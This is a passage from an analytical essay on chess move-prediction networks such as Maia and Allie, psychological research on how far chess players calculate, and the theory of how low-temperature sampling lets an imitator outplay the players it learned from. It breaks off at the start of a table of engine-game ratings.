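These ratings don't agree well with the live study. A player rated 1459 should score about 89% against opponents rated 1100, but Maia's performance rating of 1251 in the study corresponds to about 70%. A player rated 1686 should score about 1% against opponents rated 2500, but Maia scored about 11%. Both results are much closer to even than the ratings predict, perhaps because the bots played under different settings or because strong players were careless in games against a bot. If the same thing happened to Allie, the study makes all five systems look better calibrated than they are. The comparison between the systems is less affected, because they all faced opponents from the same site.

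### How accurate predictors lose games

Allie's policy predicts human moves about 4 points better than Maia, but the two performed almost identically against 2500-rated players, and both lost badly. Rare blunders can explain such results, as with Maia1900.

Suppose two players are evenly matched, and we change one of them so that 1% of its moves lose the game at once. Over 40 moves, it will make such a move in about a third of its games. Its score falls from 50% to 33%, equivalent to a loss of about 120 rating points. If 3% of its moves lose at once, its score falls to 15%, equivalent to a loss of about 300 points. A rate of just under 4% would lower its score to the 11% that Allie's policy achieved against 2500-rated players.

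Mistakes this rare barely affect the usual measures of prediction. If a network wrongly assigns 3% of its probability to losing moves in every position, its cross-entropy rises by only about 0.03. Its accuracy doesn't change if its first choice stays the same.

Improbable moves explain only part of Allie's weakness. The greedy version never plays them, because it always plays the move the network rates most probable, but it still performed 240 points below its 2500-rated opponents. Greedy play recovers only about a third of the policy's shortfall, so the network's most probable move must often be one that a strong player would reject.

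The failed smothered mate, in which Black's queen captures the mating knight, is one such position. A search of a few dozen rollouts should find that capture. A player rated 2038 described something similar after beating Allie's policy. Allie had made what looked like a bad piece sacrifice, and the player could find no line in which it worked.

Zhang and colleagues report another sign that prediction accuracy and playing strength can diverge. Players often mentioned that Allie blundered late in the game, but its prediction accuracy increases as the game goes on and rises sharply near the end. This can happen because late positions usually offer fewer sensible moves, which makes the next move easier to predict. But a late mistake is more likely to decide the game, and the opponent has less time to make one in return.

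A program can also match people's strength without matching their moves, as McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found with weakened versions of Stockfish. To match the moves, it has to predict where and how people will blunder, as well as how often. CSSLab (2020), the Toronto group behind Maia, report in a summary of their research that Maia predicts the exact mistake more than 25% of the time even when the player makes a terrible blunder, such as leaving the queen to be captured. That is impressive for mistakes that might have been random, but Maia still misses up to three-quarters of them.

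### Whether predicting experts requires search

Search made Allie slightly better at predicting the moves of players rated 2300 or higher. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that search is crucial for modelling expert players. That conclusion is too strong, because the experiment shows only that search helped one particular network. A better network might make the same improvement without it.

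Maia-3 scores 1.2 points higher without search than Allie does with it. *Chessformer* leaves Allie's adaptive search out of its comparison by rating because running it would have taken too much computation. But if search adds only about 1 point to Allie's score among very strong players, Maia-3 is probably ahead there too, since it leads earlier predictors without search by up to 5 points.

The accuracies in *Matilda* also show how much a network can improve at predicting experts without search. For players rated 2500 to 2800, Maia-2 matched 52.0% of moves, the Maia-3 model of the same size matched 58.8%, and the larger Maia-3 model matched 61.2%. For players rated 900 to 1200, the three models were within 3.4 points of each other. Maia-2 is less accurate for the highest-rated players partly because it treats everyone rated 2000 or above alike. But at 2500 to 2800, the larger Maia-3 model's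 2.4-point gain over the smaller one is more than search probably added for Allie.

Search can still improve predictions for players rated 3000 or more, for whom adding Stockfish to Maia-3 produced a 6-point gain. For experts below that level, the evidence suggests that search can correct a network's mistakes, but that a larger or better-designed network can correct many of them too.

The case for search is stronger when the aim is to play as well as experts. In the live study, every system without search performed at least 200 points below opponents rated 2400 or more, and neither changing the rating setting nor always playing the most probable move closed the gap. But those systems were all weaker predictors than Maia-3. *Chessformer* reports no games between Maia-3 and people, so it is unclear whether Maia-3's higher accuracy on expert moves comes with fewer decisive blunders. A fairly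 direct test would be to have Maia-3 play 2500-rated opponents with and without Allie's adaptive search.

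## Studies of how far chess players look ahead

Maia-3's accuracy is evidence about imitating planners only to the extent that the players it imitates were planning. If they chose most of their moves without looking ahead, the network had little planning to reproduce. Psychologists have argued since the 1940s about how much chess players calculate, and records of online games now show how long players think about each move.

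### Recognition and search

The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot had players think aloud while they chose a move. His main result, according to Gobet's *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess*, was that world-class players did not consider many more moves than weaker experts but turned to the promising ones much earlier. De Groot judged that Max Euwe, a world champion, understood a position better after five seconds than a strong amateur did after fifteen minutes. Skilled players could also memorise a briefly shown position almost perfectly.

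In 1973, William Chase and Herbert Simon attributed these abilities to chunks, familiar groups of pieces that players store in long-term memory. According to *Planning, Cognitive Reflection, Inter-Temporal Choice, and Risky Choice in Chess Players*, a chunk has three or four pieces and is linked to typical moves. In an example from *Templates in Chess Memory* (1996), recognising an open file, a column without pawns, might prompt a player to consider moving a rook there. Gobet and Simon later added templates, larger patterns with slots for the details that vary.

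The psychologist Dennis Holding argued that skill comes more from search, general knowledge and evaluation than from recognition, and that chunks are too small to explain the choice of a move. *Exploring resource-rational planning under time pressure in online chess* (Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, 2025) cites Holding's 1992 review for the observation that impairing search seems to affect experts more than novices. This is hard to explain if experts rely mainly on recognition.

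The two accounts overlap. Chase and Simon held that recognition happens at every step of a search, and Gobet built a computer model, SEARCH, that works this way. At roughly grandmaster level, with 150,000 chunks, 62% of the moves it considers during look-ahead come from templates, 23% from chunks, and 15% from general rules of thumb. This resembles a tree search guided by a policy. Evidence that experts depend on recognition therefore doesn't rule out that they also calculate. De Groot's comparison also left out weak players, and later think-aloud studies suggest that experts do search deeper than non-experts.

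### Playing with less time

Researchers have tried to separate recognition from look-ahead by studying games with little time for search. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search*, used matches in which Garry Kasparov played several grandmasters at once, and found that he performed only slightly below his tournament level. With four more matches added, Gobet gives a median performance rating of 2682 and an interquartile range of about 204 points. But Kasparov's performance fell by around 100 points, enough to turn an even score into 36% and to move him from first in the world to about tenth. He also had far more time than people spend on most blitz moves, since at three minutes a move, six boards leave about half a minute for each.

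*The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance* (Burns, 2004) analysed three samples of blitz tournaments, in which players had five minutes for the whole game, less than 5% of the normal time. Blitz performance accounted for up to 81% of the variance in the players' ratings (a correlation of 0.9).

This doesn't mean that recognition accounts for 81% of chess skill. If the lack of time made every player exactly 300 points weaker, blitz results would still rank the players perfectly. People who recognise patterns well may also calculate well, and a strong player can calculate a short line in a few seconds. Burns also found that blitz narrowed the differences between players, as expected if search contributes to those differences, although the narrowing was smaller among stronger players.

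Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst (2003) used a chess program to find blunders by top grandmasters in six editions of the Monaco tournament, and compared them with those in classical games between the same players. They generally counted a move as a blunder if it was at least 1.5 pawns worse than the program's choice.

| Type of game | Average time per move | Blunders per 1,000 moves |
|---|---|---|
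| Classical | About 3 minutes | 5.02 |
| Rapid | Under 30 seconds | 6.85 |
| Rapid, without sight of the board | About the same as rapid | 7.63 |

Chabris and Hearst concluded that search matters more than Chase and Simon had claimed. Gobet concluded nearly the opposite, arguing that if search were the key to skill, cutting thinking time by five-sixths should raise the number of blunders by more than 36.5%.

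That objection is weaker than it looks, because the number of positions to search grows exponentially with depth. If a player considers three moves at each step, cutting the number of positions to a sixth shortens the search by less than two half-moves. Gobet also points out that the count includes only gross errors, while top-level games may be decided more by an accumulation of small ones. In any case, the extra blunders occur only about once in 550 moves, too rarely to noticeably affect a predictor's move-matching accuracy.

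More recent work gives deliberation a larger role. *Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise* (2026) reports that even elite players play substantially worse under time pressure. In *Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality* (2020), players with an extra hour on the clock deviated from an engine's choice about 9 percentage points less often. But they deviated about 2 points more often for each extra minute they spent on a move, presumably because players think longest in difficult positions. Comparing quick moves with slow ones is therefore a poor way to measure the value of thinking unless the positions are equally hard.

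### Planning depth in a simpler game

Chess is too complicated for researchers to reconstruct a player's search from the moves alone. *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) therefore used a game in which two players try to place four pieces in a row on a 4×9 board. Its model of a player estimates the value of a position by adding up simple features, such as three pieces in a row. The model searches possible continuations, drops unpromising ones and sometimes overlooks a feature.

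The researchers fitted the model to each of 40 people, and it predicted 40.8% of their moves in games left out of the fitting. They compared it with 22 alternatives and found that tree search was essential for predicting moves well. The model also partly predicted how long people took and where they looked, with average correlations of 0.35 and 0.54. The researchers did not fit the model to these measurements, so the correlations support it, though only ten people took part in the eye-tracking.

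Van Opheusden and colleagues defined planning depth as the length of the best line in the model's search tree. In a learning experiment, 30 people played five sessions, and their estimated depth rose by about a quarter of a move per session. Their ratings rose by an average of 90 points, of which the researchers attributed 36 to deeper planning and 46 to fewer lapses of attention. Depth also rose with practice among 1,000 users of a mobile app.

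In another experiment, 30 people had 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move. Each additional second raised their estimated search depth by 0.04, or about 0.6 between the shortest and longest limits, but they did not play better. According to the model, they overlooked more features when they had more time, which cancelled the benefit of the deeper search.

The estimated depths of four to six moves are probably too high. van Opheusden and colleagues acknowledge that players report lower numbers, and that their model often keeps searching after its decision has settled. A version that stops earlier gives lower depths but the same increase with practice. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (2026) argues that people new to a game mostly rely on quick, shallow simulation. It uses a search of about depth 5 only to model an experienced player.

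The game also has far fewer patterns to learn than chess. Gobet and Waters (2023), in *Searching for answers*, call it "relatively simple", and van Opheusden and colleagues expect knowledge of less obvious features to matter more in chess. Even in their own game, better pattern recognition may have allowed deeper planning. Experts were better at reconstructing from memory the features that the model uses, which might help them evaluate positions faster and so look further ahead in the same time.

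*Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning* uses networks trained on a very large set of these games to estimate how accurately any model could predict the moves. This approach assumes that a trained network predicts moves better than the planning model does, even though the people making the moves seem to plan.

### Thinking time and the value of calculation

If online players think longer where calculation would help them, they are probably calculating. Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, tested this on 519 million moves from 12.49 million Lichess games played in 2019, a subset of the data that the Maia group had compiled. They defined the benefit of computation in a position as

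ΔU = U(m_deep) − U(m_shallow),

where m_shallow is the move Stockfish prefers after looking one half-move ahead, m_deep is the best move it finds in a much deeper search, and U is the player's chance of winning after a move, judged by a search of 15 half-moves. If both searches choose the same move, the benefit is zero. If the shallow choice leaves a 50% chance and the deep one 65%, it is 0.15.

Under all eleven time controls, players took longer over a move when the benefit of thinking further was greater. When that benefit rose from 0 to 0.4, average thinking time rose by about 0.67 seconds in one-minute games and 6.7 seconds in ten-minute games. The relationship was slightly stronger for better players, and it remained so when Russek and colleagues replaced the move Stockfish chose after a shallow search with the move chosen by a model trained to imitate lower-rated players.

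The effect is reliable but explains only a little of how people use their time. Within one player's game, the rank correlation between thinking time and benefit was mostly between 0.1 and 0.2. The correlation is low partly because players cannot know what a calculation will reveal before doing it. Russek and colleagues therefore also calculated an expected benefit, treating the result of a deeper search as uncertain.

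Suppose a player first estimates that move A has a 55% chance of winning and move B has 52%, and each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Calculating both moves exactly and picking the better one would gain an average of 1.6 points over playing A. If the first estimate for B were 35%, the expected gain would be almost zero. This expected gain predicted thinking times better than ΔU did, and it still predicted them in positions where deeper search did not change the best move.

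It may also explain a finding in *Not all Chess960 positions are equally complex* (2025). In fast Lichess games by players rated 2000 or more, average thinking time peaked where the gap in evaluation was only about a tenth of a pawn. Players can't gain much by choosing correctly between two moves that close, but they don't know the moves are close until they have looked. They may also be hesitating.

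Better evidence would be that extra time leads to better moves. Kuperwajs and colleagues looked for this in two middlegame positions that recur often on Lichess, with more than 12,000 moves from each. By the measure above, calculation had no benefit in the first position and a benefit of about 0.15 in the second. Players with more time thought longer in both positions, especially the second. Their moves improved only in the second, and the improvement soon levelled off.

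Weaker players gained the most from extra time in the second position, while stronger ones already chose well in the fastest games. But two positions are a narrow basis for general conclusions. A position that recurs thousands of times after move 15 may well come from a familiar opening, so some of the strong players may have remembered the right move.

Strong players also agreed more often on a move in this position when they had more time. Longer thinking can therefore make people more predictable, but only to a predictor that reaches the same conclusion.

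*Matilda* found that engine search improved its predictions of elite players' moves most, by 41% in cross-entropy, where Maia-3's first choice had a tactical refutation and the player avoided that move. It attributes this to human calculation. But choosing only cases in which the player avoided the mistake favours search, and a strong player may have recognised the refutation without calculating it.

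### How much of the training data depends on calculation

How many moves involve calculation depends on what counts as calculation. If checking whether the opponent can take a piece is enough, most moves probably involve some. For testing predictors, it is more useful to say that a move depends on calculation if the player would have chosen a different move without it. None of these studies measures the share of such moves, but the clock gives a rough idea of how large it can be.

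A player who makes 40 moves in a five-minute game and spends three seconds on each of 30 of them has 21 seconds for each of the other ten. In a three-minute game, the same pattern leaves nine seconds for each of those ten moves. In a ten-minute game with five seconds for each quick move, it leaves 45. Perhaps a quarter of a blitz player's moves can get serious thought, and the player often ends up choosing the move they first had in mind. A reasonable guess is that calculation changes 5 to 15% of moves in blitz and 10 to 25% in ten-minute games.

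The effect of rating on this share is less clear, but the share probably rises somewhat with rating, and the calculations behind those moves become longer and more accurate. Strong players calculate better and seem to choose more carefully when to do it, but they also recognise more good moves immediately. Weak players have more to gain from calculation but often get it wrong. Both changes would fit the larger benefit of search that Jacob and colleagues found for stronger players, although that result has other possible explanations.

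When so few moves depend on calculation, overall accuracy is a poor test of whether a predictor can imitate planning. Suppose 10% of moves depend on calculation and a predictor matches 58% of the others. Its overall accuracy is 58% if it predicts the calculated moves equally well, and 52.2% if it misses all of them. Success on ordinary blitz games mostly shows that a network can reproduce recognition and habit, along with some short calculations.

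Slow games would be a harder test, but few people play them online. The table sorts the games that Russek and colleagues analysed into Lichess formats. They used only games with the site's default time controls, so the shares are approximate for Lichess as a whole.

| Format | Minutes + increment in seconds | Games | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullet | 1+0, 2+1 | 2.97 million | 24% |
| Blitz | 3+0, 3+2, 5+0, 5+3 | 6.41 million | 51% |
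| Rapid | 10+0, 10+5, 15+10 | 3.06 million | 25% |
| Classical | 30+0, 30+20 | 39,000 | 0.3% |

Nearly all the rapid games were 10+0. Slower games are even rarer among strong players, and rapid makes up about 6% of the games by players rated 2500 or more in *Matilda*. Kuperwajs and colleagues left out 30-minute games because even their two common positions occurred too rarely in them.

In a slow game, a player can follow a line for several minutes and reject a move for a reason that lies many half-moves ahead. A network has to predict the player's choice in a single pass, and it has far fewer slow games than fast ones to learn from. *Speed and quality of complex strategic decisions* (2026) has exact thinking times for more than 215,000 moves from about 3,600 professional tournament games. That is enough to test a predictor, but far fewer games than the 91 million used to train Allie.

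A network without search might do badly on slow games because it had too few of them to train on, rather than because it lacked search. Researchers could check this by training one network on the available slow games and another on an equally small sample of blitz games. If only the slow-game network fell well short of the accuracy possible with search, lack of data alone would not explain the failure.

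## Why low-temperature sampling can beat the players imitated

An imitator can play better than the people it copies, as the bot maia1 does on Lichess. Its creators compared it to a committee whose members make different mistakes. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), a different group from the one that built Allie, turned this idea into a mathematical theory in *Transcendence*. In their theory, the improvement comes from sampling moves at a low temperature, and the model does no planning. An imitator that outplays the people it copies is therefore not necessarily calculating.

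### Experts and their average

The theory treats each player as an expert with a policy of their own. For each position x in the training data, one of k experts, chosen at random with equal chances, supplies the move y. The probability of finding move y recorded in position x is then the average of the experts' probabilities:

f̄(y | x) = (1/k) Σ_i f_i(y | x).

Zhang and colleagues assume a learner with unlimited data and no restriction on what it can represent. By minimising cross-entropy, it learns exactly f̄, the mixture of the experts.

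A reward r(x, y) measures how good move y is in position x, for example by the player's expected score afterwards. The reward of a policy f is its average over the test positions:

R(f) = the average over positions x of Σ_y f(y | x)·r(x, y).

Transcendence means that the model's reward is higher than that of the best expert, not just the average one: R(model) > max_i R(f_i). The model only has to be better on average over all positions, so some expert may still be better in any given position.

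### Why temperature 1 is not enough

A model that samples from the mixture at temperature 1 cannot transcend. Each move's reward counts in proportion to its probability, so the reward of an average of policies is the average of their rewards:

R(f̄) = (1/k) Σ_i R(f_i) ≤ max_i R(f_i).

If three experts have rewards of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, the model gets 0.6. An average can't exceed its largest member.

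The proof covers single moves, and whole games can work differently. Suppose winning takes one good move in the opening and one in the ending. Anna always finds the opening move but finds the ending move only 20% of the time, and Ben does the reverse, so each wins 20% of their games. A model that sees only the current position finds each move 60% of the time, so at temperature 1 it wins 36% of its games, more than either player.

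If the model also receives the earlier moves, the advantage disappears. A good opening move suggests that the player is Anna, so the model mostly imitates her weak endings and wins 20%, the same as the two players. Zhang and colleagues' chess models receive the whole game record, so the limit at temperature 1 should apply to them if they learn the mixture well.

### What a low temperature changes

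As the temperature approaches 0, the model approaches greedy play, which always takes the most probable move. Zhang and colleagues prove that the model beats the best expert at all sufficiently low temperatures if and only if greedy play does. If greedy play earns a higher reward than the best expert, play close enough to greedy must too. The converse holds because they count greedy play as temperature 0. A moderate temperature can beat the experts even when greedy play does not, because it strengthens clear preferences much more than close ones.

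The simplest case has a single expert who knows the best move but sometimes plays at random. With probability ρ this expert picks any legal move, and otherwise the best one:

f_ρ(y | x) = ρ/|Y| + (1 − ρ)·f*(y | x),

where |Y| is the number of legal moves and f* is perfect play. The best move is always the most probable, so greedy play is perfect and beats the expert. This holds for any ρ below 1. With ten legal moves and ρ = 0.9, the expert plays the best move only 19% of the time, but each of the others has just 9%.

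Low-temperature sampling can recover perfect play from a player who moves at random nine times in ten and otherwise plays the best move. This depends on the errors being spread evenly across all moves, which leaves the best move as the most likely one. If a person regularly overlooks backward knight moves, a low temperature would reproduce that error.

Experts with different specialties can also complement each other. Suppose there are three players and each position has ten legal moves, only one of them good. Each player always finds the good move in their own third of the positions and moves at random in the rest. Their scores are all

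1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 0.1 = 0.4.

In any position, one player knows the good move and the other two each find it by luck 10% of the time. The mixture therefore gives it a probability of (1 + 0.1 + 0.1)/3 = 0.4, and each of the nine bad moves (0 + 0.1 + 0.1)/3 ≈ 0.067. Sampling at temperature 1 scores 0.4, no better than any of the players. At temperature 0.5, the program squares the probabilities and rescales them:

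0.4² / (0.4² + 9 × 0.067²) = 0.16 / 0.20 = 0.8.

Greedy play scores 1. The same argument works for any number k of specialists, because the one who knows the good move always gives it an extra 1/k of probability. The test positions must come from at least two specialties, since otherwise one specialist could play them all perfectly.

#### Two temperature formulas

These figures use the temperature formula given at the beginning, which raises each probability to the power 1/T. Programs usually get the same result by dividing the network's raw scores, called logits, by T before turning them into probabilities. Zhang and colleagues write their formula with probabilities where the logits normally go, so each move's weight is exp(p/τ).

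The two formulas give quite different results at ordinary temperatures. With the exponentiated probabilities, the good move in the example gets only 0.13 at τ = 1 instead of 0.4, and it reaches 0.8 only when τ falls to about 0.09. Even a move with probability 1 in the mixture would get only 0.23 at τ = 1. The proofs still hold because both formulas converge on the most probable move as the temperature approaches 0. In their experiments, Zhang and colleagues describe temperature 1 as the original distribution, which fits the usual formula but not the one in their theory.

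### A vote among the players

Greedy play amounts to a vote in which each expert distributes one vote over the legal moves and the model plays the move with the highest total. The winner needs only more votes than any other move, so the good move in the example wins with 40%, although Zhang and colleagues call this a majority vote.

They illustrate the effect with two players who each choose the good move 40% of the time and a mistake 60% of the time, but make different mistakes. A model that learned from only one of them and always picked its most likely move would make that player's mistake every time. If it learned equally from both, it would give the good move 40% and each mistake 30%, so it would always pick the good move.

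The idea goes back to Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about votes between two options. If each voter is independently more likely to be right than wrong, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the number of voters grows. *Epistemic Democracy* (List and Goodin, 2001) extended the theorem to plurality votes among many options. Each voter then needs only to be more likely to choose the right option than any particular wrong one, even if the probability of choosing the right one is far below one half. If that probability is 0.40, and the probabilities for two wrong options are 0.35 and 0.25, the right option gets more votes than either wrong one 41% of the time with 11 voters, 69% with 101 and 97% with 1,001.

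List and Goodin's figures rise with the number of voters because larger votes depend less on luck. A perfect learner's probabilities match the mixture exactly, so luck plays no part, and adding players with the same probabilities would change nothing. The benefit depends on whether the players' mistakes differ. Zhang and colleagues found this pattern in a small simulation. Five experts sorted random points into ten classes, each using a distorted version of the correct rule. A model trained on 10,000 of their labels beat the best expert when the distortions were large and the temperature was low.

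### When most players share a blunder

A vote also strengthens a mistake that most of the voters share. In the earlier position, suppose move A is a tempting blunder, B is the only good move and C is another bad one. Two of three players choose A 90% of the time, the third chooses B 90% of the time, and all three choose C the other 10%. The mixture is 0.6 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.1 for C. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 cuts the probability of the good move from 0.30 to 0.20, and greedy play always chooses A.

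Raising the temperature to 2 would increase the probability of the good move to 0.33. If every player had the probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the model would then outperform all of them. A high temperature can therefore also let a model transcend the players it imitates, but a low temperature is the useful choice when the most popular move is good.

Lowering the temperature can make play worse even if most players avoid the trap. Suppose that in the smothered-mate position where the queen sacrifice fails, 40% of players sacrifice the queen anyway and the other 60% split equally among four sensible moves. Each sensible move then gets only 15%, so the sacrifice is the most common move and greedy play chooses it. The table shows the probability of playing a good move in the three examples.

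| Temperature | Three specialists | Shared blunder | Sensible votes split four ways |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| Close to 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

A model can still transcend the players overall if such traps are rare. Suppose a fraction t of positions contain the shared blunder, and the three players are specialists in the rest. Greedy play scores 1 − t, and the best player scores 0.4·(1 − t) + 0.9·t, so greedy play scores higher if traps make up less than 40% of positions. If a wrong move in a trap does five times as much damage as one elsewhere, that limit falls to about 12%.

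Dietrich and Spiekermann discuss a related difficulty in voting in *Jury Theorems*, a philosophical survey. They argue that voters' independence and competence are in fundamental tension, and that the conclusion that huge groups are infallible rests on unjustified premises, though they accept that larger groups are more reliable. *Odds Law* (2026) derives the limit for votes between two options. Even with endlessly many voters, the majority is wrong whenever shared circumstances make each voter more likely to be wrong than right. In chess, the position can be such a circumstance.

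Weaker dependence between voters also reduces what a vote can achieve. If γ is the correlation between voters, *Odds Law* gives the number of independent voters that n of them are worth as

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)γ).

With γ = 0.1, a thousand voters are worth about ten.

Votes among language models show how much shared errors can reduce a majority's accuracy. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a majority of nine models was right 72% of the time, compared with about 94% expected if their errors had been independent. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that missed a legal question picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 of them scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Language models may share more errors than people do, because they learn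 from similar texts.

Chess players share some blunders too, and Maia can sometimes predict the exact mistake. Maia's prediction is its most probable move, so greedy play would repeat the blunder in those positions. Where Maia doesn't predict the player's blunder, greedy play would at least avoid that particular mistake, so a low temperature can still remove many errors.

### The assumptions

The theory assumes that all the experts meet the same positions equally often, but real players don't. Someone who always answers White's king-pawn opening with the Sicilian Defence contributes many moves from the Sicilian and probably knows it well. The mixture therefore gives more weight to the players who are most familiar with a position. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that such unequal weights might allow transcendence even without lowering the temperature, and leave the case to later work.

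Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, took up this case. They replaced the equal weights 1/k with g(i | x), the probability that a move recorded in position x came from expert i. For two experts, a and b, they proved that sampling at temperature 1 can beat both only if

E[(r_x(f_a) − r_x(f_b))·(g(a | x) − g(b | x))] > 0,

where E is the average over test positions and r_x(f) is the reward of f in position x. In words, each expert should tend to supply more of the data in positions where they are the better player.

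The mixture's lead over a is the average of g(b | x)·(r_x(f_b) − r_x(f_a)), because the mixture differs from a only when it copies b. Its lead over b is the same expression with a and b swapped. Both leads must be positive for the mixture to beat both players, and adding them gives the condition.

Suppose Anna finds the good move in 90% of open positions and 30% of closed ones, and Ben's percentages are reversed. If open and closed positions are equally common, each player finds the good move 60% of the time. A mixture that takes half its moves from each player in both kinds of position also finds it 60% of the time. But if each player supplies 80% of the moves in the kind of position they play better, the mixture finds it 78% of the time (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78), without any change of temperature.

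The condition is necessary but not sufficient. If Anna scored 0.9 in open positions and 0.8 in closed ones, while Ben scored 0.3 and 0.7, the condition would still hold with the same weights, but the mixture would score 0.75, below Anna's 0.85.

The assumption of unlimited data is the furthest from real chess. In the example with three specialists, about 30 recorded moves from a position would put the good move three standard errors ahead of any given bad move. With 100 specialists, the good move's probability is only 0.109, against 0.099 for each bad move, so the same margin would take about 19,000 recorded moves from the same position.

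In the middlegame, the training games usually don't include enough moves from the same position to take a majority vote, so the network has to combine evidence from similar positions. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this gap, which they place after about move 15, and point out that their model's internal states group positions meaningfully, for example by which side is winning. This evidence is encouraging but indirect, because two positions in which White is winning may require completely different moves.

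The model must also handle the positions that its own moves lead to. *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (Cunningham, 2023) mentions a common problem with imitating experts over a sequence of decisions, which is that the imitator has no example to follow in situations absent from its training data. In the theory of transcendence, this problem can't arise because every position has some probability of appearing in training.

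### Other ways to surpass the experts

Voting is one of several ways an imitator might surpass its sources. Cunningham listed five in 2023. An imitator can average out noise, combine people's specialties, interpolate between their answers, generalise from their data with better prior assumptions, or make explicit use of knowledge that people apply but cannot state. Abreu and colleagues distinguish three. Skill denoising removes errors that differ between experts, skill selection follows whichever expert knows the subject, and skill generalization combines pieces of knowledge that no single expert has all of.

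They tested all three with invented facts about some 25,000 fictional people, places and other entities. Simulated experts wrote short texts about what they believed, some of it false. A language model trained on these texts had to complete statements of fact. In the denoising experiment, each expert's false beliefs were random. With 100 experts who each knew as little as 20% of the facts, the model got over 80% right at temperature 0. At temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to a single expert's.

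To test skill selection, Abreu and colleagues divided the facts into 5,000 areas and had experts write more about the areas they knew. With enough experts, the model became almost perfect, even when each expert knew only 1% of the facts. The researchers present selection as the remedy for misconceptions that many people share. But the experts' false beliefs in this experiment again seem to have been random rather than shared, so voting may have contributed to the result.

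Cunningham argues that language models work well because people mostly write about what they know, and that an imitator does worse if people also answer questions outside their expertise. This selection may matter less in chess than in writing, because players have to move in every position they reach, including ones they understand poorly. They can choose their openings and steer towards positions they like, though their opponents will try to stop them.

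In the generalization experiment, the model had to combine two facts known to different experts, such as who wrote a certain film and what prize that writer won. It answered 34% of these questions correctly, compared with 20% for a simple guessing strategy. More varied wording in the training texts raised the model's accuracy to 37%. When the model was allowed to name the intermediate person or thing first, it answered more than 60% correctly.

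A chess network would be doing something similar if it combined one player's knowledge of a sacrifice with another's knowledge of the best defence, and it might need internal look-ahead to do so. The experiment suggests that combining even two steps in a single pass is hard to learn. But joining two facts is much simpler than comparing many lines of play, and results from a language model of this kind may not apply to a network trained on millions of games.

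### What the theory implies about search

Once a model has the right probabilities, lowering the temperature requires no look-ahead, because the program only compares numbers the network has already produced. Greedy play can't choose a move that none of the experts would ever play, since the mixture gives such a move a probability of zero. Zhang and colleagues say that their results show errors being removed and are not evidence of new abstract reasoning.

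The human moves a model learns from may reflect a lot of calculation by the players. Suppose each player works out a four-move combination 40% of the time and otherwise plays one of many other moves, none more than 10% of the time. A model that learns these frequencies and always plays the most likely move will start the combination every time. It is more reliable than any of the players because it reuses the results of their calculations, much as in amortization. Good results in tactical positions therefore don't show that the model calculated anything.

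Unlike low-temperature sampling, search can correct mistakes that most players make. If most players miss the defence against a queen sacrifice, a low temperature makes the sacrifice more likely, while a search of a few half-moves can find the defence. The earlier experiments are consistent with this. Lowering the temperature removed little of the best-predicting search's advantage over Maia1900 alone. It should have removed much more if search had mainly been correcting random errors. Greedy play also made up only part of Allie's shortfall against strong players.

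The theory also doesn't explain how a network obtains the right probabilities in a position it has never seen, because it assumes a perfect learner that already has them. A real network has to compute them from the board, whether by looking ahead or by recognising patterns, and lowering the temperature could improve its play in either case.

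## Chess transformers that outplay their training data

Zhang and colleagues tested their theory by training three chess networks on games between weak players and rating each one at several temperatures. At a very low temperature, two networks played better than the strongest players they had learned from, and the third matched them.

Zhang and colleagues' networks are called ChessFormer 1000, ChessFormer 1300 and ChessFormer 1500, after the highest player rating in their training games. They have almost nothing in common with the similarly named design behind Maia-3. *Chessformer* describes a network with one token for each square of the board, while these networks read only the written record of a game. Monroe (2024) had also used the name in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, for a design by the Leela team.

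### Learning chess one character at a time

Each ChessFormer has 50 million parameters. It reads and writes ordinary chess notation, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", one character at a time. Zhang and colleagues started with about a billion Lichess games from January to October 2023 and removed those above the cap. The networks learned from the moves and results alone, without the players' ratings or the rules of chess. Training covered about 12.5 billion characters, or perhaps 35 million games.

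A ChessFormer plays by continuing the record of the game so far, and it loses if it fails to write a legal move in five attempts. The extra attempts help less at low temperature. At temperature 1, a model that writes an illegal move one time in ten will fail five times in a row only once in 100,000 moves. At 0.001, all five attempts are practically identical, so the model loses as soon as its first choice is illegal. The rule therefore can't explain why the models did better at low temperatures, though it may account for some of their losses at 1.5, the highest setting tested.

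Because the model writes moves one character at a time, a low temperature doesn't quite produce the vote the theory describes. Suppose 30% of players would move a bishop to b5, 25% a knight to f3 and 20% a knight to c3, with the rest spread over other pieces. The most popular move is Bb5. But the first character is the letter of the piece, and N has a probability of 45%, compared with 30% for B. A model that always takes the most probable character will write Nf3, which only a quarter of the players would choose. Such cases may be uncommon, but the experiment sharpened the probabilities of characters rather than those of whole moves, which the proofs cover.

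### Ratings obtained from engine games

At a temperature of 0.001, ChessFormer 1000 and ChessFormer 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500, although Zhang and colleagues elsewhere put ChessFormer 1000 at about 1450. These two models exceeded the rating caps on their training data only at low temperatures, as the theory predicts. ChessFormer 1500 reached a rating similar to that of the players in its training data.

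Zhang and colleagues tested the ChessFormers only against other programs. They first had three weakened versions of Stockfish play several hundred games on Lichess against three of the Maia bots, whose ratings come largely from games with people. They used the results to rate the Stockfish versions, then had each ChessFormer play 100 games against each version. The last three columns of the table give the expected scores for models of different strengths, calculated with the Elo formula.

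| Opponent | Rating | Score of a 1500 model | Score of a 1300 model | Score of a 1000 model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
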